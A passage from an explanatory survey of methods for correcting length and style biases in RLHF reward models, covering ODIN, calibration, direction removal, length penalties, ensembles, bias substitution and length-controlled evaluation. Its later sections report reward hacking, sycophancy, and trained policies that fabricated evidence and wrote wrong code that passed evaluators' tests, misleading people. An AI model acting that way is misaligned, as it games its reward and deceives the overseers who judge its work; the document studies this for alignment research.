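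Policies trained with ODIN did improve. The researchers trained them with PPO and with ReMax, a form of REINFORCE, and had GPT-4 compare their answers with Vicuna's. To allow for GPT-4's own length bias, they compared policies whose answers had the same average length. Above 210 tokens, the ODIN policies always did better, even though the ordinary reward model was used with a length penalty and a cap on the reward. Eight college students also preferred the ODIN policies' answers at every length tested, by a larger margin as the answers got longer. But Zhang and colleagues found that ODIN lowered the gold reward under PPO. The method adds almost no computation at scoring time, but the developer has to retrain the reward model.

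### Length preferences that are not a straight line

A zero correlation between length and score rules out only a straight-line relationship. If answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens score 0, 1 and 0, the correlation is zero, yet the reward model favours 200 tokens. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore learns the shape of the length preference before removing it.

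They first train an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, bias included. A small separate network then receives only the length of each response and learns to produce a number, r̂, that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward model's score. Finally, the reward model trains on

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + |ρ(r, r̂)|

so it has to predict preferences while becoming uncorrelated with anything the network can infer from length. The two models take turns, eight steps each, because the preference changes shape as the reward model trains.

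The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would be too weak for the steep part of such a curve or too strong for the flat part.

On Qwen 2.5 7B, the correction barely changed overall accuracy (70.1% before, 69.8% after). Accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% when the preferred answer was longer and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% when it was shorter. On the same data, ODIN scored 78.6% when the preferred answer was longer and 59.5% when it was shorter. The reward models were also used to relabel 8,000 pairs for DPO. Responses from the policy trained on the corrected labels averaged 174 tokens, against 254 with the ordinary labels. That policy also had a higher length-controlled win rate against the starting model (62.2% against 58.6%).

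Zhao and colleagues tested only DPO on existing pairs and best-of-8 sampling, so no policy could move to lengths that the network had never seen. They also question whether the correlation between reward and length should be zero, since people often prefer detailed answers and some prompts ask for them.

### A length preference that depends on the question

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, build on that objection. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old may want a long answer, they argue, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct one. Their reward model keeps ODIN's two heads and adds a third, which sees only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

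r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + w(x) × r_L(x, y)

They trained this model and three others on WebGPT's comparisons, using Vicuna 7B as the base model, and split the test pairs into length-sensitive and length-neutral ones.

| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Rank correlation with length | Errors on length-sensitive pairs (%) | Errors on length-neutral pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 0.51 | 19.5 | 64.2 |
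| Balanced data | 59.1 | −0.11 | 44.3 | 37.2 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | −0.07 | 45.1 | 39.1 |
| Prompt-dependent | 63.2 | −0.02 | 30.5 | 46.6 |

Balancing and ODIN roughly equalised the two kinds of error but made the model less accurate overall. The prompt-dependent model was the only correction that raised accuracy. The test is somewhat indirect, because the researchers sorted the pairs by the relative lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, not by what the question called for.

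After PPO, GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with the ordinary policy's. The prompt-dependent policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, the ODIN policy won 28% and lost 31%, and the policy trained on balanced data won 25% and lost 45%. Answers averaged 198 tokens before training, 261 with the ordinary reward model, 228 with the prompt-dependent one, 206 with ODIN and 125 with balanced data. The policy trained on balanced data had evidently learned to write answers that were too short.

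The extra head adds 0.75% to the time needed to score a response, but it still rewards length on some prompts. The policy can't change w(x), which depends only on the prompt, but where w(x) is high, the policy can still increase its reward by adding tokens.

### Adjusting the scores of a finished reward model

All of these methods require training a reward model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of a finished one, using only a batch of responses that it has already scored. They assume that each score is the sum of the response's true quality and a bonus that depends only on its length, and they estimate the bonus, b(L), as the average score of responses of about that length. The corrected gap between two responses is

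[r(y₁) − r(y₂)] − [b(L₁) − b(L₂)]

Suppose a 300-word answer scores 1.9 and a 100-word answer scores 1.3, while answers of about those lengths average 1.8 and 1.0. Subtracting the averages leaves 0.1 for the longer answer and 0.3 for the shorter one, so the longer answer's lead of 0.6 becomes a deficit of 0.2. Its original lead was smaller than the 0.8 its length would predict. In practice the researchers estimate b, the average score at a given length, with a smooth curve fitted mainly to nearby lengths, so they don't have to choose which lengths count as "about 300 words".

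This correction raised the average score of 33 reward models from RewardBench's leaderboard by 3.1 points, with changes for individual models from −1.0 to +9.2. Subtracting 0.001 from the reward for each character raised the average by 2.2 points, with changes from −1.8 to +6.0. Correcting 300,000 reward scores took 30 seconds on a single processor. The more a reward model favoured length, the more the correction helped.

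The method assumes that longer and shorter answers are equally good on average. If longer answers are better, b(L) includes that difference, and subtracting it removes reward that the longer answers deserved. The curve also describes one batch of responses, so a developer would have to refit it as the policy's answers changed.

Fein and colleagues found a further problem when they used the method to pick the best of 64 answers to each of 512 chat prompts. With all prompts pooled, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04, as intended. But best-of-n chooses among answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average rose from 0.10 to 0.12. Three of the five reward models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. On grade-school mathematics, the share of selected answers that were correct fell from 62.1% to 61.2%. A curve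 fitted to all prompts at once mixes the effect of length with differences between prompts, as pooled correlations do. However, Fein and colleagues were comparing the method with one of their own.

### Removing a direction from the final state

Fein and colleagues' own method also leaves the reward model untrained. It looks for the bias in the final hidden state. For length, they average the states of correct mathematics solutions written at length, average the states of concise correct solutions, and take the difference. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction p. They then remove from each new state h the part that lies along p:

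h_new = h − (p · h) p

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose the verbose solutions average (5, 6) and the concise ones (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing by its length of 5 gives p = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the head's weights are (1, 0.5), and that we compare a long answer with state (4, 2) to a short one with state (3, 0).

| Answer | State | Score before | Amount along p | State after | Score after |
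|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | (4, 2) | 5.0 | 4.0 | (1.6, −1.2) | 1.0 |
| Short | (3, 0) | 3.0 | 1.8 | (1.92, −1.44) | 1.2 |

The long answer was ahead by 2 points and is now behind by 0.2. With a linear head, we can get the same result by leaving the states alone and changing the weights from (1, 0.5) to (0.4, −0.3), which are the original weights minus their component along p. The correction is a one-off edit to the head, so it adds no computation to scoring. It also removes any information about quality along p, together with the length bias.

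The table shows how often five reward models scored a correct solution above a wrong one, before and after the edit.

| Reward model | Concise, before (%) | Concise, after (%) | Verbose, before (%) | Verbose, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 3 0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 3 8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
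| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| RewardBench 2 team, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |

The same procedure corrected DeBERTa's preference for verbose solutions and the newer models' bias against them. It left DeBERTa slightly worse than guessing on both kinds of solution. The newer models lost almost nothing on concise solutions and gained between 2.1 and 19.3 points on verbose ones, though the smallest gain is within the margin of error. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

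An edit based on a direction found on mathematics doesn't necessarily suit other text. On RewardBench 2, such an edit raised the rank correlation between length and score from 0.37 to 0.44 for the RewardBench 2 team's model. The edit raised the scores of longer answers because the model had scored long mathematical answers too low, but on general prompts the model already gave longer answers higher scores.

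For the best-of-64 test, the researchers therefore built a new direction from the longest and shortest answers to 293 chat prompts. The average size of the within-prompt correlation, which was already weak, fell from 0.10 to 0.04, but the selected answers improved little. Answers chosen by the corrected models won 51.1% of length-controlled comparisons against the original models' choices, though the RewardBench 2 team's model did significantly worse after correction, at 46.2%. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa.

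The method worked better on hedging. Removing the hedging direction cut the newer models' penalty for a hedged correct answer from 23–31 percentage points to less than 2. But it also compressed the scores. For one Skywork model, the average gap between chosen and rejected responses fell from 20.2 to 5.2 points, so an unchanged KL penalty would be nearly four times as strong relative to the scores.

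Removing the agreement direction did not correct sycophancy. On grade-school mathematics, it raised the rate at which the RewardBench 2 team's model agreed with users' wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%. On questions the model had got wrong on its own, its agreement with right suggestions fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. Fein and colleagues found that, for most of the models, a linear classifier on the final state could tell the two kinds of agreement apart little better than chance. If the state contains little information about whether the user is right, no edit to the head can make it reward agreement only when the user is right.

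Several stylistic features can raise an answer's score at once. Fein and colleagues can remove several directions together after adjusting them so that they don't overlap. Removing the directions for length, position and hedging left accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 69.3%. Shinoda and colleagues also intervene when the reward model scores a response, but on individual neurons, most of them in layers long before the final state.

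### Penalties during policy training

A developer can also leave the reward model as it is and change the reward the policy receives. The KL penalty limits all movement away from the reference policy, good and bad, so most corrections for length add a term of their own. The simplest subtracts a fixed amount per token:

r(x, y) − α × length(y)

Choosing α is difficult. In the earlier example, a reward model that gave 0.002 points per extra token made the average answer 50 tokens longer. Huang and colleagues used a penalty of 0.001 points per character for comparison, which is about 0.004 points per token, since an English token averages roughly four characters. With that penalty, the policy would lose a net 0.002 points for each extra token, and its answers would become 50 tokens shorter. The right α also changes during training as the policy's answers change.

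In the *ODIN* experiments, a length penalty gave better answers at a given length than the ordinary reward, but it helped less than the second head. *ODIN* also tested capping the reward at ±c, so that a response with an extremely high score earned no more than c. A suitable cap improved the policy, while a cap of 1 stopped it from learning much. Tighter limits on the size of each PPO update gained about 2.5 points, but the best limit was harder to find once the reward was capped. A main reason to correct the reward model is that it spares developers this tuning.

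With GRPO, a penalty that is added to the reward can do worse. Li and colleagues found that it reduced the task reward at every strength they tried, because the policy shortened its answers rapidly and neglected their quality. They multiply instead:

rescaled reward = R × S, where S = 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

The table compares adding S with multiplying by it for a group of four answers, with α = 0.33, the value they used.

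| Answer | R | Length relative to group average | S | R + S | R × S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, long | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.57 | 0.60 |
| Good, short | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.76 | 0.77 |
| Bad, long | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Bad, short | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

When the length term is added, being short raises an answer's reward by 0.19 points whether the answer is good or bad, so a policy that can't improve its answers can still raise its reward by shortening them. When the length term is multiplied instead, being short adds 0.17 points for a good answer and 0.02 for a bad one.

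Multiplying works only if the reward can't be negative. With a raw score of −2, a long answer multiplied by 0.67 gets −1.34 and a short one multiplied by 0.86 gets −1.72, so the long answer would score higher. Bradley–Terry scores are often negative, so the method depends on Li and colleagues' first step of mapping the reward to the range from 0 to 1.

They chose α in a short trial at the start of training, looking for the largest value that kept an answer with the highest reward in its group and average length above the group's mean at least 99.9% of the time. If such an answer fell below the mean, training would discourage the policy from writing its best answers. At α = 1, answers became much shorter but the policy improved little.

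This method raised Qwen 3 8B's Arena-Hard score from 77.2 to 92.8 with almost no change in answer length. Its advantage over ordinary GRPO was clearer for Qwen 3 4B, whose AlpacaEval score rose to 44.1 but fell to 33.9 under GRPO. The 4B model's answers averaged 859 tokens, compared with 1,993 under GRPO. Answers grew longer early in training and shortened once the score had levelled off.

Because S depends on relative length, doubling the length of every answer in a group changes none of the rewards. The method therefore sets no target length and only pushes the policy towards the shorter answers in each group. GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards in the group, so if all the answers are equally good, length alone decides which ones the policy learns from. Li and colleagues drop groups in which every answer earns the maximum reward. They also advise checking for answers cut too short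 in safety-critical uses, where someone may need the full reasoning. Any of these penalties can also change how much the policy gains from features other than length, which needs a separate check.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, usually trained on the same preferences with different random seeds. Developers can use an ensemble without first identifying which feature causes the errors. If one model wrongly gives a response a high score, the others may not.

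Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining the scores that several reward models give the same answer: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance between the scores.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Nonsense that fools one model | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
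| Correct but padded | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The mean still ranks the nonsense above the plain answer, while the two more cautious rules rank it below. All three put the padded answer first because every model gives it a similarly high score, so the minimum is high and the variance is close to zero.

No rule of this kind can help with an error that all the models share. Each model's score can be written as q + s + e, where q is the true quality, s is the shared error, and e is an error specific to that model. Averaging k models divides the variance of e by k if those errors are independent, but leaves s unchanged. The variance between models depends only on e, so it cannot be used to detect s.

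Reward models in an ensemble are likely to share errors because they usually learn from the same labels, which in AI feedback may all come from one language model. In Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-64 test, reward models from other pretraining seeds showed about three quarters of the gain. An ensemble can discount the other quarter, but the gain that the models share mixes real quality with shared error, and the two can't be separated using the scores.

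Ensembles help within those limits. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, a much weaker KL penalty was enough with an ensemble than with a single reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles beat single models, and that models with different pretraining seeds made better ensembles than models that differed only in their later training, but even these didn't eliminate reward hacking. Pretraining a language model several times is far more expensive than training several heads on one, so most developers would have to use existing base models from different families.

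### What each correction needs and risks

| Correction | What it needs | What it reaches | How it can overcorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pairs | Several checked rewrites per pair, and a new training run | Any feature an edit can change on its own | The model learns to ignore features that people value |
| Separate length head | A new training run with response lengths | Straight-line preferences for length | It removes credit from answers that are long for good reason |
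| Fitted length curve | A small second network and a new training run | Length preferences of any shape | It treats all credit linked to length as bias |
| Prompt-dependent length weight | A third head and a new training run | Length, by type of question | It suppresses useful length, or pays for padding, if it misjudges the prompt |
| Calibration after training | A batch of scored responses | Any feature that a program can measure | It can reverse the preference within a prompt |
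| Removing a direction | A few hundred contrasting examples | Length, hedging and, less reliably, option position, but not sycophancy | It removes information about quality and can shrink the gaps between scores |
| Fixed length penalty | One coefficient, retuned for each reward model | Straight-line preferences for length | Answers become too short if the penalty exceeds the bias |
| Rescaling within a group | Non-negative rewards and one coefficient | Differences in length between answers to the same prompt | It keeps pushing towards shorter answers |
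| Ensemble | Several reward models, and several times the scoring compute | Errors that the models don't share | Cautious rules can reject good answers that the models disagree about |

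## Checking whether a correction removed the bias or moved it

Most of these corrections come with evidence that the targeted bias shrank, but fewer come with evidence about what the policy learned instead. If extra length no longer raises the score, training still moves the policy towards whatever does. A correction can therefore remove one bias from the reward and leave the policy exploiting another, which *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) calls bias substitution.

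### Test data and the policy's own answers

Developers test a correction on data that exist before training, such as benchmark pairs or a batch of responses the reward model has already scored. These data do not include the trained policy's answers, which depend on the corrected reward.

Take a developer who fits the reward model's scores on the test data as a weighted sum of features,

r(x, y) ≈ g₁ × length + g₂ × confidence + …

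and subtracts g₁ × length from every score. Repeating the fit on the same data now gives a weight of zero for length and the same g₂ for confidence. Algebra guarantees this, so it is no evidence about what a policy will do.

Published corrections have also left some length bias in place. Huang and colleagues' calibration nearly removed the link between length and score across all prompts, but a link remained within each prompt in the best-of-64 test. Lamparth and colleagues report that, after the calibration, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers on chat prompts and longer ones on grade-school mathematics, where the preference was stronger than before. With the RewardBench 2 team's model, the share of selected mathematics answers that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

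### Five outcomes of one correction

Suppose a reward model scores answers on three features, each measured in standard deviations of the reference policy's answers:

r = 0.4 × length + 0.2 × confidence + 1.0 × quality

People care only about quality. If the features are normally distributed, the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1 shifts each feature by its own weight, plus every other feature's weight times the correlation between the two.

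Suppose the reward model gives confidence a weight of 0.2 and length a weight of 0.4, and longer answers contain more hedging, so that length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. Before any correction, confidence shifts by 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0. Removing the length term leaves a shift of 0.2, because the reward for length had been cancelling out the reward for confidence.

The table applies this correction to five reference policies. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated in all of them.

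| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.12 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.20 | +0.12 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.20 | −0.12 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.12 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

Lamparth and colleagues also count it as substitution if confidence rises and quality stays the same. "No effect" means no effect on quality or on other unwanted features. The answers become 0.4 standard deviations shorter in all five rows, so a developer who checks only length cannot tell the rows apart.

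### Why a test score cannot tell them apart

Only the reference policy differs between rows. The reward model, the correction and the definition of quality are the same. If the developer's test data come from somewhere else, such as a public benchmark, every figure computed from those data is also the same in every row, including accuracy, the correlation with length and agreement with people.

Lamparth and colleagues' main theorem is that, for one fixed set of test data, there are four reference policies for which the same correction leads respectively to success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. Any score computed on the test data alone is identical in the four cases, even if the developer knows the true reward of every test answer. Adding more features to the score does not help. The missing information is how the features vary together in the reference policy's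 answers, because those are the answers whose probabilities the training changes.

According to a companion theorem, the developer can tell which outcome occurred by measuring quality and the other unwanted features in the answers of two policies, one trained with the correction and one without. This is true almost by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes.

The theorem shows that such cases exist but not that they are common. Its proof assumes three normally distributed features, a perfect optimiser, and test data that differ from the reference policy's answers. A developer who samples from the reference policy and knows β can weight each sample by exp(r/β) to estimate what the best policy would write. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

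Benchmarks can still help in choosing a reward model despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models trained on labels with different amounts of noise. Benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with those of PPO. Accuracy can distinguish a good reward model from a bad one even when it doesn't show whether a particular correction worked.

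### A length penalty that left a policy overconfident

To look for substitution in ordinary training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward was the score from the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2, minus a length penalty:

r(x, y) − λ × tokens / 100

The experiment used a length penalty λ of 0, 4 or 8, with four random seeds at each value. At λ = 8, an extra 50 tokens lowers an answer's score by 4 points.

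The researchers then tested the policies on questions with known answers, using MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and TriviaQA, which requires an answer in the policy's own words. On TriviaQA, the policy also stated the probability that it was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked its answer against the reference. To measure sycophancy, the researchers challenged the policy's answers and counted how often it abandoned a correct one.

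| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy (%) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Average stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged (%) | 65 | 58 | 65 | 60 |

The penalty shortened answers and left MMLU accuracy unchanged, but TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by 4. Without the penalty, TriviaQA accuracy and stated confidence stayed near their starting levels, so the penalty, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the change. Stated confidence also became a less reliable guide to whether an answer was correct. The chance that a random correct answer had higher stated confidence than a random wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

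Most of the increase in overconfidence came from lower accuracy. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points at λ = 0 and by 43 at λ = 8, and 15 of those 19 extra points came from additional wrong answers. The evidence that the policy got worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that the optimisation shifted to confidence, and overcorrection would also lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues call the result substitution because confidence rose too. They had reason to expect that, since a length penalty discourages hedging and Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model scores hedged answers lower. But Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the reward depended more on confidence in the trained policies' answers, and they don't explain why a policy that writes less should get more trivia wrong.

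The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, so the four seeds must have given quite different results, and most of the changes at λ = 4 are within the margin of error. The team did not measure whether the policies more often declined to answer, which could also lower accuracy, though they think it unlikely. The experiment covers one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

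Other work they cite makes the result more plausible. Another team trained three policies with a length penalty, but the win rate still fell late in training, and example answers showed excessive refusals. An audit of the same Skywork model tested 17 features of answers and found 10 that the reward model favoured but a strong AI judge disfavoured. These 10 included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

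Sycophancy did not change measurably in the GRPO runs, but a length penalty could plausibly raise it. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit posts whose authors were in the wrong, according to other users. After adjustment for the model and the post, answers that endorsed the author's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, perhaps because disagreement needs explaining. However, when the same models gave only a yes-or-no verdict on each post, siding with the author was not reliably related to the length of their full answers.

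### What 30 published corrections reported

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward bias, and none reported enough to rule out substitution.

In five of them, the true reward fell in at least one setting. One is the data balancing by Singhal and colleagues. Lamparth and colleagues found the drop in two others by re-testing them. The calibration by Huang and colleagues made the selected answers worse with two of five reward models, and removing a direction from the final state, which Fein and Lamparth had themselves proposed, made them worse with one of five.

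Twelve works reported a better policy but too little about other features of its answers to show whether the bias had moved. They include *ODIN*, Kim and colleagues' work on counterfactual pairs, and Zhao and colleagues' work on a fitted length curve. The remaining 13 either trained no policy or did not isolate the correction's effect on quality. None of the 30 works measured how confident the policy's answers sounded.

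This standard is demanding, and no study could meet it completely, because there is always another feature to measure. Many of the twelve may have removed the bias without substituting another, even though they didn't rule substitution out. The classification also requires deciding which features are unwanted, and many are partly useful. Lamparth and colleagues treat a partly useful feature as useful, so their scheme will miss some cases in which training pushes it too far.

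Some drift is also inevitable, so they count a change only if it exceeds its margin of error. With one feature and a 95% margin, chance alone produces a false alarm 5% of the time. With ten independent features, it produces at least one about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). They accept the extra false alarms because they consider a missed substitution worse.

### A procedure for testing a correction

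Their recommendations amount to the following steps:

1. List the features that should not change. Length, confidence and sycophancy are the minimum, and formatting and hedging are worth adding.
2. Choose at least two reference policies from different model families.
3. Optimise each policy against the original reward and against the corrected one, with best-of-n or a short run of PPO or GRPO.
4. Measure correctness and every listed feature in the resulting answers, and report the differences with their margins of error.
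5. Report the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction, since a smaller spread makes the same KL penalty stronger.
6. If correctness falls, repeat the test with only part of the correction, such as a quarter, a half and three quarters.

The last step, testing partial corrections, separates two kinds of overcorrection. If any of them beats the uncorrected reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction removed something useful, and weakening it won't help. A developer can also fit the correction separately on human and AI labels, because the two versions may lead to different outcomes.

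With two policies, two rewards and four seeds, step 3 takes 16 training runs. Best-of-n takes much less compute, but it only selects among answers that the reference policy generates, so it can miss a bias that appears only after training has moved the policy some way from where it started.

Liu and colleagues came close to this procedure when they tested *BiasReducer*, which edits a head to reduce its reliance on several features at once. On pairs where style conflicts with people's votes, the edit raised a 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy from 20.3% to 56.1%. They then compared the edited model with the original in best-of-n sampling and in the GRPO runs already described. They report less unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy at comparable quality, but they did not measure confidence or accuracy on questions with known answers, the two measures that changed in Lamparth and colleagues'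 experiment.

### Length-controlled win rates

Correctness is easy to check on trivia but not on open-ended requests. For those, developers usually report a win rate against another model. Judges compare the policy's own answers with the other model's, so the theorem about test data doesn't apply. But a win rate doesn't show which features produced the wins, and the judges may favour the same features as the reward model.

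AlpacaEval has a language model compare each answer with a baseline model's answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* adjusts the result for length. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, it fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. In simplified form:

log-odds of winning = model term + instruction term + c × (length − baseline length)

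Setting the length difference to zero gives an estimate of how often the policy would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Suppose its answers are 300 words longer on average and it wins 70% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.85. If the length coefficient c is 0.002 per word, length accounts for 0.6 of the 0.85. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to a win rate of 56%.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that adjusting for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's leaderboard from 0.94 to 0.98. Proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, generally moved up the rankings. That fits the suspicion that open models had been exploiting the judge's preference for length. But Arena voters also tend to choose longer answers, so a closer match with their rankings doesn't prove that the length bias is gone.

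The adjustment can also remove too much. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compares it with human judgements on three sets of GPT-4 answers. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each set won against the usual baseline answers.

| GPT-4's answers | People | AI judge | AI judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
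| Written for higher quality | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

The unadjusted win rate was closer to people's than the adjusted one in every row. The regression estimates how an answer would do at a different length, but if a concise answer lost because it left something out, adding the missing content would make it a different answer. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* proposes comparing each answer with a baseline answer of similar length instead. With this method, people preferred the concise answers 29.6% of the time and the AI judge preferred them 28.4% of the time. The two rates were also within about a percentage point of each other on the other sets.

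Length-controlled win rates still depend somewhat on length. In an experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when it was asked for shorter or longer answers. A gap of a few points between two policies can therefore come from a difference in answer length.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, with one strength per chatbot. Its style control adds terms for differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages:

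log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + c₁ × (difference in length) + c₂ × (difference in headings) + …

The strengths then describe how the chatbots would compare if their answers had the same style. If A wins 57% of votes against B, the log-odds are 0.28. If A's extra length and formatting account for 0.20 of that, the adjusted win rate is 52%. Lamparth and colleagues review evidence that length was a dominant style factor in the votes and that controlling for it substantially reordered the rankings.

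Both regressions adjust only for the features in their formulas, which don't include confidence, flattery or invented detail. A policy that moved from padding to overconfidence would therefore keep any votes its confidence won. The regressions also can't separate length from anything useful that comes with it. If longer answers win because they are more complete, the regressions attribute those wins to length and deduct them.

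### Judges that share the reward model's preferences

With AI feedback, the model that judges the final policy may be the one that labelled the reward model's training data, or a close relative of it. This can hide false gains, as in an experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite. A policy was trained with GRPO, and a weak language model decided which rubric items each answer satisfied. As training went on, the policy earned credit for items it had previously missed. A panel of stronger judges rejected 39% of this new credit early in training and 65% by the end.

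Judges without the rubric rated the trained policy above the starting model only on completeness, and below it on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. Lamparth and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a judge whose instructions are independent of the reward.

Choosing a judge from a different developer does not fully solve the problem, because GPT-4 and Claude differed from human judges in the same direction in tests by Cui and colleagues. Giving the judge a narrower task also helps. On TriviaQA, Claude Haiku only had to decide whether an answer matched the reference, which left little room for a preference about style.

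### What human judges miss

Human evaluation avoids errors that only AI judges make, but training can exploit people's mistakes too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, a policy built on Llama 2 7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO against one of two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of such arguments. In the programming task, the policy was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which earned a reward if its program passed the problem's two simplest tests. Using only two tests imitated human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

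The team then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They judged whether each output was correct, without knowing whether it came from the policy before or after training.

| Measure | Reading, Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of outputs that people accepted (points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
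| Wrong verdicts by people, before and after training (%) | 40.8 → 48.2 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after (%) | 46.7 → 70.2 | 41.0 → 65.1 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Acceptance rose in all three cases while correctness hardly improved. With the task-specific reward, people were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The last row covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise.

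The trained reading policy fabricated evidence more convincingly, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often when arguing for wrong answers. The trained programming policy wrote incorrect programs that were harder to read but passed every test the evaluators tried. In one example, the program written after training passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, down from 58.3% before training, but only the earlier program failed an evaluator's test.

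Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations for the increase in evaluators' errors. The evaluators spent slightly more time on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540), and between 71% and 90% of them made more errors after the policy was trained, depending on the task and reward. When the researchers trained policies on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often, so the original rewards were at fault. The study is limited to two tasks, small models and evaluators with little time, and only the reading task used a learned reward model.

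The team also tried to detect incorrect programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It did little better than chance on the policy trained with PPO, although a similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

A developer who reads a few dozen answers before release has the same difficulty as these evaluators, and usually less time for each answer. Questions with known answers help, because the developer can count the wrong answers that people accept as well as the answers they like. Tools such as search engines and AI assistants may also help, as they did for the people who labelled data for Skywork-Reward-V2.
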